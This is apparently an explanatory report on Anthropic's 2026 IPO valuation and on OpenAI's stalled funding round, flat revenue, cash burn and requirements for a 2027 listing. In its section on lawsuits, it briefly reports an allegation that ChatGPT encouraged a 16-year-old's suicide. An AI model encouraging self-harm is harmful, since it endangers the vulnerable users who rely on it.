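| $111.50, first trade | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $121.04, close on 3 December | $1.60 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

Depending on the count, the valuation therefore matched either the figure near $1 trillion that investors had asked for or the $1.4 trillion that others may have hoped for. The two counts still caused confusion in December. On the 3rd, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) at almost $2.2 trillion, although the share prices they used differed by only 3%.

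Private funding rounds normally use the larger share count, so Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May is best compared with its $1.49 trillion value at the offer price, not the $1.10 trillion figure. The larger count is also the better one for comparing Anthropic's market value with a private valuation of OpenAI.

The larger count slightly overstates what a company is worth to its present owners, because employees usually pay the company something to turn options into shares.

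### What a first-day rise shows

A first-day rise means some investors would have paid more than the offer price. If Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at the first day's closing price instead of $83, it would have received another $15.6 billion. Critics of IPOs call this difference "money left on the table", and it goes to the investors who were allotted shares.

The sum depends heavily on the day, though. Anthropic had sold its shares for $1.2 billion more than their market value at the close on 24 November, but for $42 billion less than their market value on 3 December. Nothing in the business changed enough in those six trading days to explain a $43 billion difference.

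The small number of people who trade in the first minutes set the opening price, and many of them missed out on the offering and are keen to get in. A high opening price therefore doesn't mean that most investors agree with it. By the end of the second day, a buyer who paid $83 in the offering had made 7%, while one who bought at the opening had lost a fifth (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic's $83 IPO*).

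Anthropic sold a record dollar value of shares in a bad week for AI companies, and the price held for at least a few sessions. The shares fell below $83 soon afterwards, so it is hard to argue that the banks set the offer price much too low.

### What changed for OpenAI

OpenAI's investors can now look up the price of its closest rival every day. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the trading firm StoneX, told Reuters that Anthropic's listing "sort of serves as a valuation for the wider AI ecosystem". Parekh had argued in August that the price investors accepted for Anthropic would set the terms for OpenAI. But Anthropic's fully diluted value ranged from about $1.3 trillion to more than $2.2 trillion between 25 November and 4 December, so a bank using it to price OpenAI could have reached very different valuations a week apart.

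Anthropic also has more money to compete with. The $117.6 billion it raised nearly equals the $122 billion that private investors committed to OpenAI in March, and adds to the more than $110 billion that Anthropic already held in the summer. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told Bloomberg that the company thinks the money positions it "really well." The proceeds alone exceed the computing bills due by September 2027. Anthropic can now also offer listed shares to recruits and to the owners of companies it wants to buy.

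OpenAI has also lost some of its scarcity value. Before November, most people who wanted to own part of a leading AI developer had to buy shares in a company that did many other things, such as SpaceX or Microsoft. They can now buy shares in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors in private shares were competing fiercely for Anthropic's and that demand for OpenAI's was weaker.

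The listing's effect on OpenAI's own IPO depends mainly on how much money investors have left for AI. Altman told Semafor that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). He had an interest in saying so, but the public put $179 billion into SpaceX and Anthropic within six months. Anthropic also raised its IPO price during a market fall, and its shares recovered within days of dropping below that price.

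The opposite view is that earlier listings use up the available money. It goes back at least to June, when analysts cited in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) argued that going first could be decisive. There are some signs of investor fatigue. Only 0.2% of the fund company Vanguard's self-directed customers bought Anthropic on its first day, against 0.5% for SpaceX, Almazora writes, although Anthropic's shares did not start trading until midday. On 20 November, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 14.5%. However, other AI shares had been falling for weeks before Anthropic's IPO, so it would be wrong to blame the IPO for draining money from them.

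On this evidence, OpenAI should be able to find buyers, but it can't be sure of the price. Rules that Nasdaq changed in May could also help. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) explains that large new companies no longer have to wait long to join the Nasdaq-100. If OpenAI chose that exchange and qualified, index funds would have to buy its shares within weeks, as they did with SpaceX and will with Anthropic.

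The date of OpenAI's listing could matter more than whether it comes before or after Anthropic's. Anthropic's insiders agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 180 days (a lock-up). Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names the lock-up's expiry as one of the main risks to the share price. The 180 days, counted from the IPO's pricing, end in mid-May 2027. About 12 billion existing shares were not part of the IPO, more than ten times the number the public bought. Amazon, Google and the founders may keep most of theirs, but employees and early investors have waited years to sell. If OpenAI listed that spring, it would be offering shares to the same investors at the same time as Anthropic's shareholders.

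## November and December 2026: OpenAI's funding round and flat revenue

While Anthropic was selling $119.5 billion of shares in November, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors. At the rate OpenAI was using up cash, $20 billion would last about half a year. The round's valuation matters more than the amount raised, because its investors will expect an IPO to value the company higher.

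### The round from September to December

*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors approached OpenAI in mid-September, proposing to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing its latest models and growing demand for Codex. It then set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

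By the end of October, OpenAI had lowered its targets for both the amount raised and the valuation. The Financial Times reported on 30 October that the company was seeking about $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Some articles still gave the higher valuation in November. Early that month, Friar confirmed the approximate valuation, saying that the round remained open and valued OpenAI at almost one and a half times its March figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Her statement is consistent with $1.25 trillion, which is 47% more than the March valuation of $852 billion.

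Reports conflict on how much OpenAI has raised. On 12 November CNBC reported $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times reported only about $11 billion and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. CNBC may have counted promises and the Financial Times only completed investments, but OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation or either figure. It still had between $5 billion and $9 billion to raise.

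*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the December report. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of the adviser's wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The expected participants include SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. SoftBank already has tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, so unlike a new investor, it has a reason to support the valuation.

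*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some investors also disliked OpenAI's attempt to present the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Critics questioned its non-binding spending commitments and unclear annualized figures. Investors negotiating the price have a reason to tell a newspaper that demand is weak, so their remarks deserve some caution. But OpenAI would have had little reason to cut its price and extend its deadline if it had plenty of willing buyers.

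The reduced price is only 4% above what investors had offered, unprompted, in September. By the time OpenAI lowered its target, AI shares had fallen and the company's annualized revenue had turned out to be $50 billion by its usual method, not $70 billion. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times the higher revenue figure but 28 times the lower one. Anthropic then listed in November at well under the $2 trillion first expected, which made even the reduced price harder to defend, according to the Financial Times.

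### Was "the first half of 2027" a new delay?

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) described this as a delay from 2026. Kitson attributed the delay to Anthropic's flotation.

The dates do not support either account. Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, and Altman ruled out 2026 in September, more than two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. The December report therefore narrowed the window for an already planned listing from a full year to six months. That window also fits the one-year horizon Altman gave staff in June.

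A listing in the first half of 2027 would also match what one person told Bloomberg in September, that the new funding could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. Altman had originally wanted to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. However, OpenAI has not announced this narrower window, and Forlini (2026) still wrote on 4 December in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company planned to go public "sometime in 2027".

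### Two months without growth

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported in early December, citing unnamed people. That was about the same as at the end of September and about 20% below the company's internal target.

A 20% shortfall at $50 billion implies that OpenAI's target was about $62.5 billion. Reaching that from $50 billion in two months would have required growth of 25%, or about 12% a month. Annualized revenue had grown by 77% in the third quarter, or about 21% a month, so OpenAI had already planned for a sharp slowdown, but revenue did not grow at all.

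OpenAI is still ahead of the plan it had at the start of the year. It recently told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue for 2026, about 16% more than it had previously forecast, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. It expects nearly $13 billion of that in the fourth quarter. Steady sales of $50 billion a year come to $12.5 billion a quarter, so this forecast allows for very little growth before the new year.

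Landymore reports that insiders told the Journal that customers had not increased their spending. That explanation for the flat revenue is worrying for a company that charges by use, because such a company usually grows fastest when existing customers use its models more. Use may still have grown, though, if OpenAI's average price fell.

### Why growth stopped

The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked it. One wrote that he "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Programmers can switch agents easily, so a disappointing coding model could quickly hurt revenue.

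But the timing suggests that GPT-6.2 was only part of the problem. The post ID of that tester's review on X dates it to about 17 November. If the model came out around then, it could have hurt sales for two weeks at most, and it can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October.

An abandoned model may explain October better. OpenAI had reportedly planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but dropped it, according to *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026), a Chinese article on the October fall in chip shares. Customers waiting for an improvement on September's GPT-6 Astra therefore had to wait longer, and many were unimpressed by what they eventually got.

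Rivals released several models that autumn, but some came too late to explain OpenAI's lost sales. Google's Neon appeared in late November, and Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, showing that it was gaining market share. Amazon introduced its open model Ergo in December, after the period in question. Opus 5.5 is the more likely cause. According to Anthropic's IPO filing, it cut the cost of a task by 40%, so it threatened OpenAI on price as well as quality.

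The effect of OpenAI's own price cuts is harder to assess. They helped to win customers in the third quarter, but the September figure already reflected any cuts made by then. They could have held back revenue in October and November only if OpenAI cut prices again, or if customers moved to the lower prices gradually as they renewed contracts or switched models.

Share prices on 4 December are weak evidence that investors saw a problem specific to OpenAI. Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave 12%, while Anthropic was roughly flat. Anthropic should have fallen too if investors had concluded that businesses everywhere were spending less on AI. But Nvidia may have fallen for other reasons. Its shares had been falling for weeks, and its former chief executive had testified before a Senate committee the day before.

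OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It told Fortune that enterprise annualized revenue had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, where it sells products under a programme called Daybreak. None of this contradicts the Journal's report. The enterprise figure covers July to September, before growth stopped. Advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year in August, and would have had to grow more than thirteenfold in three months to close the gap of $12.5 billion. OpenAI gave no sales figure for cybersecurity.

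### Two figures for one quarter's loss

In November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the Financial Times later reported a loss of $13.5 billion, which includes pay in shares. If pay in shares accounts for the whole difference, it cost $2.6 billion, or 26 cents for every dollar of revenue.

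Companies often leave this cost out because they pay it in stock instead of cash. But it still costs the other shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks when employees receive new shares. US accounting rules require companies to count it, so the $13.5 billion is closer to what OpenAI would have to show in an S-1.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
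| Operating result, counting pay in shares | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.9 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue, counting pay in shares | $2.35 | $1.03 |

Anthropic's adjusted profit is calculated from its reported 11% margin, which also excludes donations. Anthropic did better than OpenAI by almost $13 billion on either measure. OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had lost from operations since its founding.

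### How long the cash will last

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 杨 writes that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. It used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the $45 billion forecast leaves $41.3 billion for the other three quarters, an average of almost $14 billion each.

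Computing contracts and hardware caused most of the increase. OpenAI is developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device, and it must spend money on both long before they bring in revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it now has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The company was spending more cash than it brought in, so its balance should have fallen. Part of the increase may have come from the new funding round and from later instalments of the $122 billion that investors committed in March, or the two figures may count different things.

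At OpenAI's forecast burn of $40 billion a year, $130 billion would last more than three years, but that forecast assumes that revenue triples. If revenue instead stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, $55 billion less than the company expects, and OpenAI cut costs by 50 cents for every dollar of the shortfall, it would burn $67.5 billion that year. At that rate, the $130 billion would last less than two years. OpenAI could spend less on research or delay new data centres, but its suppliers' contracts may limit how quickly it can do so.

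### The computing commitments

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI estimated that its computing agreements would cost about $750 billion through 2030, according to 杨. This total is much less certain than the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing, because Anthropic had to tell the SEC when its payments fall due and which large contracts it can exit, while OpenAI has not published this information. Some of OpenAI's commitments are non-binding, which irritates investors who want to know its future costs but would help the company if demand stayed weak.

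The agreements would be very expensive even for a company that met its sales targets. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, Dina reports. Free cash flow is the cash left after paying for operations and investments, so a negative figure roughly means cash burn. If computing cost $750 billion over those years, revenue would have to cover at least the remaining $472 billion, plus staff and all other costs. OpenAI expects $140 billion of revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined, so it would need at least $332 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $111 billion a year, just to pay for computing.

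The July projection also implies that OpenAI's need for outside money will grow. The company now expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined. If the five-year total still holds, that leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. An IPO that raised $60 billion, the minimum OpenAI discussed in 2025, would pay for roughly one of those years.

OpenAI plans to borrow some of the money, as Anthropic does. The major agencies have not given OpenAI a credit rating, which is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many funds cannot lend to an unrated company, and others charge it more.

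Suppliers could help with this. 郑 mentions reports from October that Broadcom, which is helping to develop OpenAI's chip, was in early talks about raising $50 billion of debt to fund the chip's development and purchase. Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee for $250 billion of data-centre financing. Nvidia would then pay lenders if OpenAI did not, so they could accept a lower interest rate. Nvidia would sell more chips but would bear much of the loss if OpenAI failed.

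AMD has offered OpenAI a different incentive. As OpenAI buys AMD's chips, it earns, in stages, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That is roughly a tenth of AMD, which was worth about $1 trillion in early October, so the full block would have been worth around $100 billion then. The shares would lose value in the same kind of downturn that would hurt OpenAI's sales.

### Can revenue reach $105 billion in 2027?

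OpenAI's revenue forecast of $105 billion is three times its expected revenue for 2026, but only just over twice its annualized revenue of $50 billion. If OpenAI starts 2027 at that $50 billion pace, its annualized revenue will have to be well above $105 billion for much of the year to make up for the early months.

Suppose annualized revenue is still $50 billion in January, so that sales that month are $50 billion ÷ 12, or $4.17 billion. If sales then grow by the same percentage *g* every month, revenue for the year in billions of dollars is:

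4.17 × ((1 + *g*)¹² − 1) ÷ *g*

For this to equal 105, *g* must be about 12.7%. Annualized revenue in December would then be 50 × 1.127¹¹, or about $186 billion. Slower growth leaves the company far short:

| Growth per month in 2027 | Revenue for the year | Annualized revenue in December |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 5% | $66 billion | $86 billion |
| 8.7%, the average in 2026 | $82 billion | $125 billion |
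| 10% | $89 billion | $143 billion |
| 12.7% | $105 billion | $186 billion |

The 2026 average comes from the rise in annualized revenue from $20 billion to $50 billion in the 11 months to the end of November. OpenAI could repeat its 2026 growth, including its excellent third quarter, and still miss the forecast by $23 billion. The required rate is also slightly higher than the 12% a month that OpenAI appears to have planned for October and November but did not achieve.

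OpenAI's growth has been uneven, however, and a few very good months early in the year would raise its 2027 revenue substantially. If annualized revenue grew by 77% in both the first and third quarters and not at all in the other two, revenue for the year would be about $113 billion. OpenAI has grown that fast in one quarter, but to do it twice more from a much higher starting point, it would probably need new models that customers clearly prefer to Anthropic's.

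The forecast will be easier to judge by spring. On the steady path, annualized revenue would be about $64 billion in March and $81 billion in May. If OpenAI's annualized revenue is still near $50 billion in March, it would need to grow about 18% a month from then on.

### What investors are paying for each company's revenue

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". The newspaper valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed and $1.4 trillion at the start of December, compared with $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. Anthropic's shares had risen from $83 to $106.45, although the newspaper's figures suggest the company lost value.

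The two figures for Anthropic almost certainly use different share counts. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.49 trillion fully diluted, a count that includes shares promised to employees. At $106.45, it was worth about $1.4 trillion counting only existing shares, but $1.92 trillion fully diluted. By then, OpenAI was valued about a third lower than Anthropic on the fully diluted count, a much wider gap than the one the investor was complaining about.

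A fair comparison also needs revenue from the same period, counted in the same way. The table multiplies each company's third-quarter revenue by four. It then lowers Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10% to remove the share that cloud providers keep, which OpenAI leaves out of its own revenue. It also adds the full $20 billion of new money to OpenAI's valuation, which 杨 says excludes it.

| | Valuation | Annualized third-quarter revenue, net | Valuation divided by revenue |
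|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current round | $1.27 trillion | $40 billion | 32 |
| Anthropic at its offer price of $83 | $1.49 trillion | $61 billion to $64 billion | 23 to 24 |
| Anthropic on 30 November | $1.92 trillion | $61 billion to $64 billion | 30 to 31 |
| Anthropic on 3 December | $2.18 trillion | $61 billion to $64 billion | 34 to 36 |

When Anthropic set its offer price, OpenAI was asking investors to pay about a third more than Anthropic was for each dollar of revenue. At Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue, OpenAI would have been worth between $930 billion and $980 billion. Two weeks later, after Anthropic's shares had risen, the same calculation gave about $1.4 trillion, close to what OpenAI had wanted in September.

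A higher price for Anthropic does not automatically justify one for OpenAI. Anthropic was close to breaking even in the third quarter, while OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it took in, so investors have good reason to pay less for OpenAI's revenue than for Anthropic's. They would also want a discount because private shares are harder to sell. However, OpenAI's revenue in November was running about 25% above its third-quarter average, which lowers its revenue multiple to 25. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for November.

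Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved quickly. Sentiment towards Anthropic improved that week, but news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out a few days later. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, the valuation Altman reportedly wanted in June, investors in the current round would lose about a fifth of their money.

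## What OpenAI must have in place to list in 2027

The SEC's rules and the stock exchanges' listing standards cover most of what a company needs for an IPO, though no law defines when it is ready. The table shows where OpenAI stood on each item in early December 2026 and what a failure or bad outcome would mean for a listing.

| Item | State | Could it stop a listing? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC review of the draft S-1 | Under way since June | Yes |
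| Audited accounts for 2023 to 2025 | Probably done | Yes, for a listing by mid-February |
| Audited accounts for 2026 | Impossible before the year ends | Yes, for a listing after mid-February |
| Controls over financial reporting | Unknown | Only if they delay the audit; otherwise they affect the price |
| Independent directors | Largely in place | Yes, but OpenAI could fix this quickly |
| Disclosure of dealings with Microsoft and other insiders | Unknown | Only if incomplete; the terms themselves affect the price |
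| Musk's lawsuit | Dismissed; appeal status unknown | Only if a court threatened the 2025 reorganisation |
| Copyright and user-harm cases | Possible cost unknown | Unlikely; they affect the price |
| Dismissal of three safety researchers | Disputed | Unlikely; it affects the price |
| Government control over model releases | Continuing | It could delay one |

### Three years of audited accounts

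To list, OpenAI needs audited income and cash-flow statements for three years and balance sheets for two, under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a staff guide to the accounting rules. Smaller companies can list with two years of audited accounts. One way to qualify is as an "emerging growth company", which must have annual revenue below $1.235 billion, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. OpenAI took in eight times that in the third quarter of 2026.

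The date of the offering determines which three years of audited financial statements OpenAI must provide. In January 2027 it could use statements for 2023 to 2025, plus unaudited figures for the first nine months of 2026. From mid-February it would need audited statements for 2024 to 2026.

OpenAI's prospectus will have to include accounts from before the October 2025 reorganisation, covering its last years under the profit caps. When one company takes over another's business, the manual requires the earlier company's accounts as well, with no gap in the audited periods.

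The audits for 2023 to 2025 are probably finished, because OpenAI's bankers were still preparing for an autumn listing when it submitted its draft in June. But a company may omit from a confidential draft any year it reasonably expects not to need when it files publicly, according to *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented* in Deloitte's IPO guide. OpenAI could therefore have left out 2023 if it already expected to file publicly after mid-February.

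The 2026 audit may be harder. OpenAI's auditor must accept how the company accounts for sales through partners, which determined whether its annualized revenue in September was $50 billion or $70 billion. The auditor must also accept how OpenAI accounts for the AMD shares it can earn by buying chips. The largest listed companies have 60 days after the year ends to file audited accounts, and the smallest have 90. Those deadlines don't apply to OpenAI yet, but they suggest it could finish the audit in March.

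Investors will also want to know what the accounts leave out. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company had no debt and spent just $46 million on capital investment in a quarter. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so much of what it has promised to pay is not yet recorded as debt. It would have to describe its large commitments in the notes to the accounts, which could show how much of the estimated $750 billion is binding.

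### Controls and personal certifications

Controls over financial reporting are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company may require a second person to approve each large payment. Managers of a listed company must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion on them, called an attestation.

OpenAI needs neither report to list. Deloitte's *6.11 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* explains that a company going public can leave both out of its registration statement and its first annual report. The exemption comes from a 2006 SEC rule, *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports*, which requires the first annual report to state that both are missing.

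Management would have to assess the controls sooner if OpenAI listed early in 2027. If it listed before mid-February without audited 2026 accounts, it would have to file its first annual report, for 2026, by 31 March 2027, and management's first assessment would follow in early 2028. If it listed later in the year, its first annual report would cover 2027, and management could wait until early 2029 to make the assessment.

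The auditor's attestation would come in early 2029 in both cases. The requirement applies only to companies that have been reporting to the SEC for at least 12 months when their financial year ends, and a company that listed in January 2027 would be a few weeks short at the end of 2027.

*Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (SEC, 2026), published in May, proposes a much longer wait. No company would need an attestation until it had been reporting for 60 months, which for OpenAI would mean early 2033. The proposal would apply even to a company worth more than $1 trillion, and it would require fewer years of accounts from most companies. Comments were due by 20 July, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), but the proposal was still pending at the end of October. The staff's latest revisions to the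 SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2026), released on 4 December, don't change the sections on how many years of accounts a company needs or how old they can be.

Altman and Friar would have personal duties much sooner. As chief executive and finance chief, they would have to certify every annual and quarterly report, starting with the first, according to Deloitte's *7.5 Internal Controls and Procedures*. They would confirm that they know of no untrue or missing material facts and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. If OpenAI listed in late June, they would have to sign the first report by mid-August.

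According to Fortune (2026), Friar said in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example by measuring revenue as a listed company would. Five months later, investors heard two figures for its annualized revenue that were $20 billion apart. The confusion shows why OpenAI needs firm rules on which figures executives may give to investors, though it doesn't show that the company's bookkeeping is weak, since neither figure came from audited accounts.

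Companies often go public after disclosing a "material weakness", a flaw in financial controls that could let a significant error into the accounts. Disclosing one can lower the share price, but it would stop OpenAI from listing only if the company's records were so poor that the auditor could not finish the audit.

### Directors and dealings with insiders

OpenAI's agreement with California already requires the independent directors and committees that US stock exchanges normally require. OpenAI could therefore make little use of the exchanges' exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder. Those exemptions don't cover the audit committee in any case. Newly listed companies can take up to a year to comply fully with the exchanges' rules.

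Under SEC rules, OpenAI directors who also sit on the Foundation's board can serve on the audit committee if they are otherwise independent. OpenAI therefore needs to check its directors' other ties but probably doesn't need a new board.

OpenAI must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 with shareholders that own more than 5%, such as Microsoft, and with its directors, senior executives and their close relatives. The disclosure must go back three financial years. The rule probably covers SoftBank too, because it announced a stake of about 11% in December 2025 and is a partner in OpenAI's data-centre plans.

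Altman's own investments will also attract attention. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded. Such deals are legal if the board handles the conflict of interest properly, but investors may worry about who benefits from them.

OpenAI must also file its most important contracts with the S-1. It can black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, but it would struggle to argue that the limit on its payments to Microsoft, which press reports put at $38 billion, qualifies. These disclosures are more likely to change what investors will pay than to prevent a sale, though incomplete ones could delay the SEC's review.

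### When the accounts become too old

The latest balance sheet in an IPO prospectus generally can't be more than 134 days old when the registration takes effect. Third-quarter figures can be used slightly longer, until the 45th day after the end of the year. After that, a company like OpenAI must include audited accounts for the full year, according to the rule text published by FindLaw.

The 45th day of 2027 is Sunday 14 February, and the Monday is a public holiday, so OpenAI's third-quarter figures expire on Tuesday 16 February. Deloitte and the law firm Kirkland's calendar, *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines and Staleness Dates for Public Companies* (2026), give the same date. Anthropic's timetable gives OpenAI a rough deadline for filing. Anthropic's registration took effect 23 days after its public filing, and its shares began trading on the 24th day.

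| Latest figures in the prospectus | Last day the registration can take effect | Last day to file publicly, at Anthropic's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16 February 2027 | 22 January |
| Full year 2026, audited | 14 May 2027 | 21 April |
| First quarter of 2027 | 12 August 2027 | 4 June, to trade by 30 June |

The first window is even shorter in practice because underwriters ask the auditor for a "comfort letter", which gives limited assurance about the figures in the prospectus and any changes since. Kirkland's cut-off for a letter based on third-quarter figures is 11 February. To price its shares by then, OpenAI would have to file by about 19 January.

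It would also be an awkward time to sell shares, with a private funding round unfinished in December and annualized revenue flat since September. The third-quarter accounts would show the earlier rapid growth, but the prospectus would also have to disclose the slowdown if it was material.

After 16 February OpenAI can't list until the 2026 audit is finished. Any new confidential draft sent to the SEC after that date would also need the audited accounts. If the audit ended on 15 March, OpenAI filed that day and the SEC's staff had few questions about the new figures, trading could begin on 8 April.

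Despite the expiry dates, OpenAI can file with one set of figures and list with the next, as Anthropic did. Anthropic filed in October with second-quarter figures that expired on 12 November. By then it had added its third-quarter results, and its registration took effect on 18 November. OpenAI could file in late April with its 2026 accounts, add first-quarter figures in May and list in June.

The latest practical filing date for a listing by Wednesday 30 June is Friday 4 June, because 24 days before the listing is a Sunday. OpenAI could hardly shorten this 24-day period, since the law requires 15 days between the public filing and the roadshow, and Anthropic took only eight more days to meet investors and set a price. A June offering would also come soon after Anthropic's lock-up ends in mid-May. On the same schedule, the latest filing date for a listing in 2027 is 7 December.

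### Musk's lawsuit and other claims

A company must describe its significant lawsuits in the prospectus, but it can generally omit a claim for damages of less than 10% of its current assets. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so its threshold is above $10 billion. Similar cases count together toward that threshold, and the company may still have to disclose a smaller case if it threatens how the company operates.

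Musk's case could have passed either test. He had sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and challenged OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Fortune reported in June that a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late. The finding protects OpenAI but doesn't settle whether it broke its early promises.

To revive the case, Musk would have to overturn the ruling on timing. Federal appeals often take more than a year, so an appeal could still be pending when OpenAI lists. If he won, that would probably lead to further proceedings rather than an immediate payment. OpenAI could list in the meantime, although investors might want a lower price. An order that suspended or reversed the reorganisation would be far more serious, because it would cast doubt on the shares OpenAI wants to sell.

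Copyright cases threaten OpenAI mainly with large damages or settlements. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and groups of authors brought similar claims. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, an exception to copyright. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful, but settlements can be much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 500,000 books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 each, compared with a legal maximum of about $75 billion for that many books.

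OpenAI could pay a settlement like Anthropic's from a few weeks' revenue. The newspaper also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its work. Such an order would do much more harm than a settlement, but it would be extreme, and OpenAI would certainly appeal.

OpenAI also faces lawsuits over harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, and other families also sued. One of the main legal issues is whether a chatbot is a product, like a car, whose maker is liable for a dangerous design. If courts decide that it is, OpenAI could face many more claims from its hundreds of millions of users and might have to restrict what ChatGPT does. Investors can only roughly estimate the cost of that risk because there have been few verdicts.

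### The three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

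Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts do not fully contradict each other, because a researcher could have sound safety reasons for talking to METR and still share something that company policy did not allow. At least in Korbak's case, much depends on what information Korbak and METR exchanged and what the job permitted.

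The three dismissals on their own wouldn't have to be in a prospectus, but they could make OpenAI's other statements to investors misleading. OpenAI will probably describe its safety work as a strength, and its agreements with two attorneys general put the mission first on safety questions. Under the Securities Act, buyers can sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement even if the error was innocent, so OpenAI's lawyers will be careful with any claim that staff can raise concerns freely. They may also warn that such disputes could make it harder to keep researchers.

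The dispute would threaten the timetable more if it led to an official investigation. SEC rules bar any company, private or listed, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Talking to METR is not reporting to the SEC, and nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI broke this rule.

### Government control over new models

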